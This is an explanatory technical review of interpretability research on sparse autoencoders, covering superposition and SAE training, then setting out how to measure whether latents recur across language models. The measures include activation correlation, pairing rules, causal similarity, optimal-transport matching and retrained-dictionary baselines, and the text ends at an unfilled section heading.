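# Shared sparse features across language models of different sizes and families

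## Sparse dictionaries and the question of whether models share features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its intermediate results are long vectors of numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse dictionary breaks these vectors down into units from a large set, most of which are inactive on any given word. Many of the units respond to something describable, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in mathematical prose. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have trained dictionaries on many models since 2023, usually one model at a time. To what extent do these dictionaries contain the same units when the models differ in random starting point, size, design or developer? The answer depends partly on how we define "the same unit".

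### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum of the initial vector and the layers' outputs is called the residual stream.

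Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose units are called neurons. A neuron produces one number per token, its activation. It then multiplies one fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

Many neurons in language models seem to stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

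*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how this could work. It assumes that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction $w_i$ in the space of activations, so that features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ produce the activation vector $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If a network uses these extra directions, then whenever one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, that is, rarely present. In one experiment, a tiny network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As they became rarer, it stored more of them, in directions that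 were no longer all at right angles.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why sparsity matters so much. In its example, three colours lie in a plane, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The vector $(\tfrac13, 0)$ could then be dark red, which is one third red and nothing else, or salmon, which is full red with two thirds green and two thirds blue. The two share a vector because the green and blue in salmon cancel vertically and reduce the red to a third. If a colour may mix at most two of the three, the ambiguity disappears, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. The paper also proves that, for suitably well-spaced directions, one matrix multiplication, an offset and a cut at zero are enough to recover which features are active,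 for any combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ of them.

However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

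In late 2026, researchers disputed the premise that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The question remains open, because *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models in a family need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

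### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does hold its features in superposition, the task is to find the directions $w_i$ and the strengths $x_i$ from activation vectors alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from the finished model. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

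$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from $z$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The terms $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents, where $n$ is usually many times $d$. The value of a latent is how strongly it fires on that token. The corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The $n$ latents together make up the dictionary.

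Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the firing strengths, so that every active latent costs something, and $\lambda$ sets how much. The penalty has an unwanted effect, which is that it also shrinks the strengths of latents that ought to be firing. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a different nonlinearity, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

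$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it.

Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed an MLP layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, using 8 billion activation vectors. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4.

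A latent is a column of a dictionary matrix, together with a record of how strongly it fires, and a feature is the property of text that people take the latent to capture. Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, uses "feature" for both. In one of their dictionaries, for example, latent 2,357 is taken to capture letters within base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. The distinction matters for any comparison of models because two dictionaries can cover the same feature with latents that look quite different.

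Feature splitting is one way this happens. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64. The dictionary of 4,096, trained on the same model, had three. One preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encode plain text. With 16,384 latents there were many more. A related fault is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires on them instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that the fault is more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. So if one dictionary has a single base64 latent and another has three, none of the three will fire on the same set of inputs as the single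 one, even if the two models represent base64 identically.

### Why two dictionaries cannot simply be laid side by side

Latent 2,357 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 2,357 in another, because the order of latents is an arbitrary result of training. Reordering the latents of any dictionary leaves every reconstruction unchanged, as long as the encoder's rows and offsets and the decoder's columns move together.

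Decoder directions look more promising, but two models have no axes in common. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors in which a model first stores its tokens. Applying an invertible matrix $M$ to all the embeddings and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that come next gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The residual stream has a similar freedom in theory, but its coordinates are not wholly arbitrary in practice. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. This does not help match two models, because Adam treats each weight separately and would work the same way if the coordinates were renumbered, so coordinate 40 in one model still has no tie to coordinate 40 in another.

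Often the two spaces do not even have the same number of dimensions. The models that Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared give an idea of the spread:

| Model | Layers | Residual-stream width | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 768 | 32,768 |
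| Gemma-1-2B | 18 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 16,384 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | 16,384 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The angle between a vector of 512 numbers and a vector of 768 is undefined. Layers are also hard to match. It isn't clear in advance which of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers corresponds to the tenth of Gemma-2-2B's 26, so Lan and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Models may also use different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. If one model receives a word whole and another receives it in three pieces, their features' firing strengths do not line up token by token. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models that share a tokenizer.

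Researchers can get around these obstacles in several ways. The simplest is to run the same text through both models and pair the latents whose firing strengths correlate best, as Bricken and colleagues did in an early comparison of two one-layer models. Once latents are paired, researchers can use geometric scores that ignore rotation to test whether latents that lie close together in one model have partners that lie close together in the other. A third approach is to learn a linear map, or stitch, from one model's activations to the other's and use it to transfer the dictionary. Finally, researchers can train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once. Each latent then has a decoder direction in each model, so no pairing is needed.

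### Strong and weak universality

The idea that separate models develop the same features is called universality, or convergent learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces the research to Li and colleagues, who showed that many neurons in a network correlate highly with neurons in retrained versions of it.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak universality. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits (sets of features with the weights that connect them) arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie what the models learn, but each model implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

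Chughtai and colleagues tested the two claims on small networks that they could reverse-engineer completely. Each network learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, as in addition on a clock with 113 hours. The networks turned the two inputs into matrices, multiplied the matrices, and compared the product with each possible answer. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations at some frequency, and many frequencies work. All the networks used this method, but the matrices they learned varied considerably. The number of matrices and the order in which a network learned them also changed with the random seed and the training settings. The researchers took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

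Language models have no such complete list of features to find, so it is harder to tell whether they share them. The answer also depends on how finely one compares features. A base64 feature may recur in every model even if its division into letters and digits does not. Lan and colleagues propose a hypothesis closer to the weak form, in which latents may differ between models but the spaces they span are arranged similarly. Strong universality is a stronger claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on a similar overall representation of the world, because it concerns individual features.

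A low match between two dictionaries does not by itself count against either form, because the mismatch may not come from a difference between the models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which compares a transformer with Mamba, a language model of a different architecture, groups the sources of difference into three nested layers. The innermost layer is the training of the dictionary, including its random initialisation, batch size, learning rate, and the amount and order of its data. The next is the training of the language model, which has its own random initialisation and data. The outermost is architecture. A difference in an outer layer also creates differences in the layers inside it, since a Mamba model cannot share a training run with a transformer, and dictionaries for two different models necessarily learn from different activations. Models of different sizes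 also have separate training runs and separate dictionaries. Wang and colleagues therefore measured two baselines, one comparing two dictionaries for the same model and the other comparing two models that differed only in their random seed. A cross-architecture score has to be judged against these baselines, which themselves fall short of perfect agreement.

Whether models share features affects how much interpretability work has to be repeated for each model. A dictionary of 16 million latents comes without labels, so a person or an automated system has to find out what each latent responds to. If latents have recognisable counterparts in other models, part of that work carries over. The same applies to findings about mechanisms and, according to Lan and colleagues, to steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chughtai and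 colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the large ones in use. If it fails, they argue, small models may still teach some general principles, but effort should shift towards automated methods that work on the large models directly.

Finding the same feature in different models is also relevant to whether features are real. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take a feature's appearance in two independently trained models as a sign that it is more than an artefact of dictionary learning, but they note that the dictionary method might still be producing such features consistently. Two dictionaries made with the same method, for models trained on the same text, already have a good deal in common.

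## Matching features by the text on which they fire

The simplest way to compare two dictionaries is to give both models the same text. If each dictionary has a latent for Arabic script, the two latents should fire on much the same tokens, even if the models' internal vectors differ.

### Correlating firing strengths

The procedure is simplest for models that share a tokenizer, because both then receive exactly the same tokens. Wang and colleagues had such a pair in the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size. They ran 1 million tokens of web text through both and recorded how strongly every latent fired on every token. This turns each latent into a list of a million numbers, most of them zero. If a latent in the first model has strengths $u_t$ on tokens $t$, and a latent in the second has strengths $v_t$, their activation correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two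 lists:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

Here $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the average strengths. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling all the strengths of one latent does not change it. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) therefore chose correlation in *Convergent Learning* to compare the neurons of image-recognition networks, whose activations have no common scale. They also tried mutual information, which detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

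Wang and colleagues had one dictionary of 24,576 latents for each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. Comparing every Pythia latent with every Mamba latent takes about 174 billion correlations. When models have different tokenizers, researchers must also cut the text into stretches that end at a token boundary in every model, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did in *SharedSAE*.

A sample of eight tokens is enough to show how the measure behaves. Take three latents with these firing strengths:

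$$a = (4,0,0,2,0,0,0,0), \quad b = (3,0,0,3,0,0,0,0), \quad c = (4,0,0,0,0,2,0,0).$$

The averages of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0.75. The squared deviations add up to 15.5 for $a$, 13.5 for $b$ and 15.5 for $c$. The products of deviations add up to 13.5 for $a$ with $b$ and 11.5 for $a$ with $c$. So $a$ and $b$ correlate at $13.5/\sqrt{15.5 \times 13.5} \approx 0.93$, and $a$ and $c$ at $11.5/15.5 \approx 0.74$.

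Latent $b$ fires on the same tokens as $a$ in different proportions, which lowers its correlation with $a$ only slightly. Latent $c$ shares only one token with $a$; its other token is the sixth in the sample, where $a$ does not fire. Its correlation with $a$ is still 0.74, because the shared token is the strongest for both latents and the products in the correlation give strong tokens most of the weight. If $c$ had fired at strength 2 on the fourth token and strength 4 on the sixth, it would also have shared one token with $a$, but the correlation would have been about −0.03.

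The many tokens on which neither latent fires inflate the score only slightly. As more such tokens are added, the average activations approach zero and the two correlations rise towards limits of 0.95 and 0.80.

Now suppose that the first dictionary has one rare latent for a feature and the second dictionary divides the same tokens between two latents. Each of the two fires exactly as the original does on its own tokens and is silent on the rest. Call the sum of a latent's squared firing strengths its energy, let the original have energy $m$, and let each half have $m/2$. Since the latents are rare, the averages are negligible, and the correlation of the original with either half is

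$$r \approx \frac{m/2}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71.$$

In general, a part with a share $s$ of the energy correlates with the whole at about $\sqrt{s}$, so three equal parts would each correlate with it at about 0.58. Two models that represent a feature identically can therefore show a correlation of about 0.7 if their dictionaries split it differently. Latents like $a$ and $c$, which agree only on their strongest token, can produce the same correlation. Distinguishing these cases requires reading the text on which the latents fire.

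The measure also gives simple features higher scores. Wang and colleagues inspected their matched pairs and found that those with correlations close to 1 were mostly latents that fire on individual tokens, such as punctuation marks, digits or suffixes. Pairs with a more complex theme mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. The two latents in such a pair may respond to the same kind of passage but fire hardest on different examples. Latents whose best correlation was below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. A low average correlation can therefore partly reflect how many complex or uninterpretable latents the dictionaries contain.

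### Choosing partners

With the correlations in hand, one still has to decide which latents to pair. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. Suppose one dictionary contains latents A1 and A2, the other contains B1 and B2, and the correlations are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best-partner rule matches each latent in the first dictionary to its most correlated latent in the second. It matches both A1 and A2 to B1, for an average correlation of 0.85. A greedy one-to-one rule pairs the two latents with the highest correlation in the table, removes them and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Here it gives up the best single pair, A1 with B1, and matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average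 of 0.8.

The best-partner rule is the most common of these in work on correlations, and it is biased upward. It maximises the same total as the Hungarian algorithm but lets features share a partner, so its total is always equal or higher, as Li and colleagues point out. Ognev and colleagues compared one shared dictionary, trained on four models, with separate dictionaries matched afterwards. They matched the separate dictionaries with the best-partner rule because it gives an upper bound on any one-to-one pairing. That is a fair choice for a rival method, but a study that uses the rule for its own main result is also reporting an upper bound.

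Chance matches between rare latents add to the bias. A latent that fires on a single token in the sample correlates perfectly with any other latent that fires only on that token. Such matches become more likely as the number of candidates grows. Leaving out latents that fire only a few times in the sample reduces the risk.

The rule is also asymmetric, in that matching dictionary A to dictionary B can give a different score from matching B to A. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their comparison in both directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an extreme example with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units and contains a perfect partner for every unit of both. Under the best-partner rule, X and Y each match Z perfectly but score zero with each other. Matching Z to X scores only 0.5, because half of Z's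 units have no partner in X.

The direction of matching matters when the models differ in size, because their dictionaries often differ in size too. Matching a small dictionary to a large one measures how much of the small one reappears in the large one, but not how much of the large one is new. Simply enlarging the large dictionary also tends to raise the score.

One-to-one pairing has the opposite fault, because it counts a difference in how two dictionaries divide a feature as a difference in what they contain. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers a range of human faces with six units and another that covers the same range with five. Five of the six units are matched well, and the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated unit. The same would happen to the split latent from earlier, with one half paired with the original and the other with whatever latent is left over.

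In practice, one-to-one matching and the best-partner rule often agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied how retraining changes a dictionary. They found that one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm gave the vast majority of latents the same similarity score as the best-partner rule. They consider one-to-one matching more principled but the difference small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents matched under one rule overlap by about 98% with those matched under the other, and favors best partners because they take much less computation to find. However, both papers compare dictionaries of the same model and match latents by the angles between their vectors instead of by firing strengths. There is less reason to expect the rules to agree for two models with dictionaries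 of very different sizes, since one-to-one matching must leave much of the larger dictionary unmatched.

### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues used activation correlation in their 2023 comparison of two one-layer transformers, which they called A and B. The models had the same design and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the MLP activations of each model, with identical settings but different tokens. They then looked for the B latent most correlated with each A latent, excluding 168 A latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

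The median best correlation was 0.72 for the dictionaries' latents and 0.46 for the models' neurons, which the researchers matched in the same way. This is good evidence that the latents recur across models more reliably than individual neurons do. Part of the gap may come from the pairing rule, though, because each latent had 4,096 candidate partners and each neuron had only 512.

The median would also be about 0.72 if a typical latent in A corresponded to half of a latent in B. Bricken and colleagues name differences in splitting as one possible reason for their low correlations. The other is that the two models learned some different features. Their figures do not show how much each contributes.

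They also examined four latents closely. Each responds to a kind of text that one can recognise from its characters alone, so the researchers could compare the latent with a simple rule for that text as well as with its partner in the other model:

| Feature | Correlation with partner in model B | Correlation with a rule for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
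| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Base64 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

In every case, the latent in A resembles its partner in B more than it resembles the category it is named after. The rules for identifying the categories are crude. The base64 rule, for example, also picks out hexadecimal strings, for which A has a separate latent. But the latents also have their own peculiarities. A's Arabic latent doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead, and when a letter takes up two tokens, it typically fires only on the second. Correlations of 0.85 and above mean that the partners share a good deal of variation that the label doesn't capture. However, these four examples are favourable, because Bricken and colleagues picked them for being easy to analyse.

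### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents that fire on the same text could still affect the model's output differently. A one-layer transformer allows an almost direct check, because the MLP layer's output goes straight to the matrix that produces the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the weights along this route gives one number per vocabulary token, roughly how much the latent raises or lowers that token's score when it fires. Bricken and colleagues call these numbers logit weights. The correlation between two latents' logit weights across the whole vocabulary is their logit-weight similarity.

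For the Arabic pair, the correlation of logit weights was only 0.23, against an activation correlation of 0.91. Each model also has a latent that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that comes next. These two latents had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated.

The individual weights largely explain this result. In the PLOS ONE pair, the full stop is the only token with a high weight, and its weight is high in both models. In the Arabic pair, tokens for Arabic characters have high weights in both. The weights of all other tokens are small and apparently scattered at random around zero. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this scatter is interference from superposition, and that these weights would ideally be zero.

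Noise across many small weights can easily hide two latents' agreement on a single token. As a rough example, suppose that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, that two latents both have a weight of 50 on the full stop, and that their other weights are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The full stop contributes $50^2 = 2{,}500$ to the sum of products, while each latent's squared weights add up to about $2{,}500 + 50{,}000 = 52{,}500$. The correlation is therefore only about 0.05, although the latents agree completely on the only token that matters. If the noise in the two latents were slightly negatively correlated, the overall correlation would be negative.

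What one would like to compare is the effect of each latent on the tokens that actually come up. One could delete each latent in turn and record how the model's predictions change on every token, but this would be expensive. Bricken and colleagues use a shortcut. If latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i(t_j)$ on token $t_j$, and the text continues with token $t_{j+1}$, they multiply that strength by the latent's logit weight for the continuation:

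$$\text{attribution} = f_i(t_j)\; v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}.$$

Computing this over a random sample of text gives a list of values for each latent, and attribution similarity is the correlation between two latents' lists. In the PLOS ONE pair, "pone" is followed by a full stop, so the weights for the thousands of other tokens don't affect the calculation. The researchers found that attribution similarity closely tracked activation correlation across the dictionary. They concluded that activation correlation is also a good proxy for similarity of effect in their one-layer models.

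Some of that agreement follows from how the attribution score is defined. Firing strength is a factor in the score, so two latents that never fire together will have low attribution similarity whatever their logit weights are. The pairs that do fire together are the informative cases, because they could have had different effects on the next-token prediction but mostly had similar ones. The shortcut also depends on the models having a single layer. In a deeper model, later layers transform what a latent adds to the residual stream before it reaches the logits, so a fixed list of weights may describe the latent's effect poorly.

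### How decoder, activation and causal similarity come apart

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out how far such measures can disagree in principle. They consider two dictionaries trained at the same place in the same model, so that decoder directions are comparable, and define three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. Activation similarity is

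$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}},$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are again the two latents' firing strengths on token $t$. This is the Pearson formula without the subtraction of averages, so for rare latents the two are nearly equal. For causal similarity, one removes each latent's contribution from the model's activations, records how the output changes, and compares the two changes in the same way.

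Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ even when a dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suppose the activation vector always points in one direction $g$ and only its length $z$ varies. A dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with two latents that share the decoder direction $g$, one firing when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is greater than 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. Now suppose the activation is always $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. Two latents with decoder directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, both firing with strength $z$, also reconstruct it exactly. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

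Causal similarity has a simple relation to the other quantities if the output depends linearly on the activations. A fixed matrix $J$ then turns each decoder direction $d$ into an effect $Jd$, and causal similarity is a product:

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

It follows that latents with low activation similarity cannot have high causal similarity, while latents with high activation similarity may or may not have it. Causal similarity depends on the angle between the latents' effects, which can be very different from the angle between their decoder directions. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two directions, $u + \epsilon v$ and $u - \epsilon v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal and $J$ maps $u$ to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the directions have a cosine of 0.98, so any matching by decoder direction would accept them. But only the $v$ component affects the output,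 so the two latents have exactly opposite effects.

These cases are artificial, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. A match on one measure should therefore be checked on another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied the vision model DINOv2, recommends that studies report both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effect on the output.

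The product formula also holds when two models each have their own matrix $J$ mapping to a shared vocabulary. In that case the cosine is close to the logit-weight similarity, and the causal similarity of the Arabic latents is roughly $0.91 \times 0.23 \approx 0.2$. Interference lowers causal similarity just as it lowers logit-weight similarity, because both count every token in the vocabulary. How informative a causal measure is therefore depends on the output it uses. Attribution similarity gives a more sensible result here because it considers only the next token.

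### Sharing a latent among several partners

All the pairing rules so far handle splitting badly because they give a latent exactly one partner. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost, can avoid this problem. Khosla and Williams describe units in one network as warehouses that send out material and units in the other as warehouses that receive it. Shipping costs less between similar units. A warehouse may divide its stock among several receivers, but it must send out everything, and every receiver must get its full share. In their version, all units in a network hold equal amounts. Applied to their three networks, the method gives Z a score of 50% with both X and Y, in either direction.

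Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent an amount in proportion to its energy, so that latents that fire often or strongly count for more. If the first dictionary's latents have shares $a_j$ and the second's have shares $b_k$, a transport plan is a table of amounts $P_{jk}$ whose rows add up to the $a_j$ and whose columns add up to the $b_k$. Moving one unit from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs $2(1 - \rho_{jk})$, which is 0 for identical firing patterns and 2 for latents that never fire together. The plan with the lowest total cost, subject to a small penalty that spreads the material out a little, provides two things. The total is a measure of how much the dictionaries differ, and the entries record where each latent's energy went. (*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also uses transport, but to calculate a distance between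 two individual latents.)

Consider again the latent that splits into equal halves. In isolation, the plan sends half of the latent's energy to each of them, so neither half is matched with an unrelated latent. Each half has a similarity of 0.71 with the original, so the cost is about 0.59. The nonzero cost shows that the two dictionaries differ, and the plan shows that they differ because the latent was split.

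Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's tokens, works in a similar way. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which absorption happens in only one dictionary. If the absorbed tokens hold 30% of the general latent's energy in the other dictionary, the plan sends 30% of that energy to the absorbing latent and 70% to what remains of the general one. Real plans are less tidy because thousands of latents compete for the same space in a full dictionary. The result also depends on using activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues construct an example with causal similarity in which the optimal plan no longer matches the fraction absorbed.

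A pair from their experiments shows how a match can be lopsided. They trained several dictionaries of 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. In each of two dictionaries, they found a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of what the second received. The second latent therefore covers nearly everything the first does and a good deal more. The best-partner rule would have given the pair a single correlation, which would not show this imbalance.

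The experiments also suggest that similarity depends on the text and latents used to measure it. The same TinyStories dictionaries differed by about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. This was not a general pattern, since the confidence intervals for the same comparison included zero in three larger models with ten dictionaries each. In those larger models, the strongest latents, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the total measured difference between dictionaries, while the weakest, which together held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Dictionaries therefore differ disproportionately in their weak latents. A median over latents, like the 0.72 for the one-layer transformers, gives weak and strong latents equal weight.

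In all of these experiments, Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model from different random seeds. They did this for four models (TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M). The version based on firing strengths needs only two dictionaries run on the same tokens, so it could in principle be applied to two different models. Earlier work that they cite used the equal-weight version on latents from networks with different seeds, but they have not tested their energy-weighted plans on pairs of models that differ in size or design.

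## How much agreement to expect: retrained dictionaries, retrained models and a different architecture

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model, with only the random seed changed, still disagree to some extent. Their agreement is a practical ceiling for any cross-model score, and the agreement expected by chance is the floor. An average correlation of 0.68 between two models is hard to interpret without knowing both limits.

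The best correlation expected by chance is highest for rare latents. If two unrelated latents each fire on 5 of 1 million tokens, always at the same strength, the chance that they share a token is about $5 \times 5 / 1{,}000{,}000$, or 1 in 40,000. Among 590,000 such candidates, about 15 will share a token with a given latent by chance, and each of these will correlate with it at about 0.2. If the latents fire on 100 tokens each, the best correlation expected by chance among as many candidates is only about 0.02.

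Scores based on angles have a lower floor. The best of $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$ with a given direction, which is about 0.16 for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this on real dictionaries by rotating one of them at random, which keeps the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match. The uncertainty in studies that match latents by angle is therefore about the ceiling.

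### Retraining a dictionary on the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They computed the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of latents twice, once from the encoder vectors, which determine what the latents respond to, and once from the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

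The similarities formed a high cluster and a low one, which makes a threshold reasonable. Paulo and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, wrote in a blog post on an earlier version of the work that a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree.

By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries produced counterparts for some of the unmatched latents, but slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

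Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched latents orphans. Many of them are interpretable, so a dictionary can lack an interpretable latent that another dictionary for the same model contains. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 as a predictor of where it fired. The matching paired it with a latent that responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.10.

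Even these figures may be too high, because Lim and colleagues also fed every dictionary the same data in the same order, which they suspect makes dictionaries from different seeds easier to match. Shared starting weights are a more serious problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers found good matches between adjacent layers in that collection.

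### The type of dictionary

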